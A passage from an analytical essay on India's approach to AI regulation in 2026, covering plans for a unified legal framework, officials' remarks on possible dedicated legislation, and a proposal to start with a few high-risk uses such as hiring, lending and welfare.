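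The government had meanwhile begun to move beyond the sectoral approach. Less than two weeks after the AIGEG was announced, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the group would push for a unified legal framework covering AI companies, including developers of large language models and chatbots. Unlike the committee's approach, such a framework could cover the software company in the hypothetical case, which neither the Reserve Bank nor a labour inspector can easily reach.

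When the guidelines came out, S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, defended a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". In July, he acknowledged that India might need dedicated legislation as the risks changed, though he thought existing laws had dealt with the early problems (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

Krishnan's remarks and Vaishnaw's later call for a law support the critics who thought existing law would not be enough, but don't show that they were right about enforcement. The officials give changes in AI's risks as their reason. The Hindustan Times linked the delay of the promised consultation paper to global concerns about AI and encryption, which have little to do with whether a labour inspector can examine a hiring model. A law written mainly in response to advanced models could leave the older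 gaps unaddressed.

Aryan reported that the themes Vaishnaw announced for the paper in October were safety, a human-first approach, skills, inclusion and limiting harm. They did not include who would enforce the rules. Pattanaik argues that the content of a law matters more than whether it passes, and recommends borrowing the European Union's risk-based design, which puts heavier duties on riskier uses. The principle is sensible, but copying the whole European system would give Indian regulators a lot of new work at once, which Rai warned against in 2018. A first law could cover a few high-risk uses, such as hiring, lending and welfare, and name the authority responsible for each.
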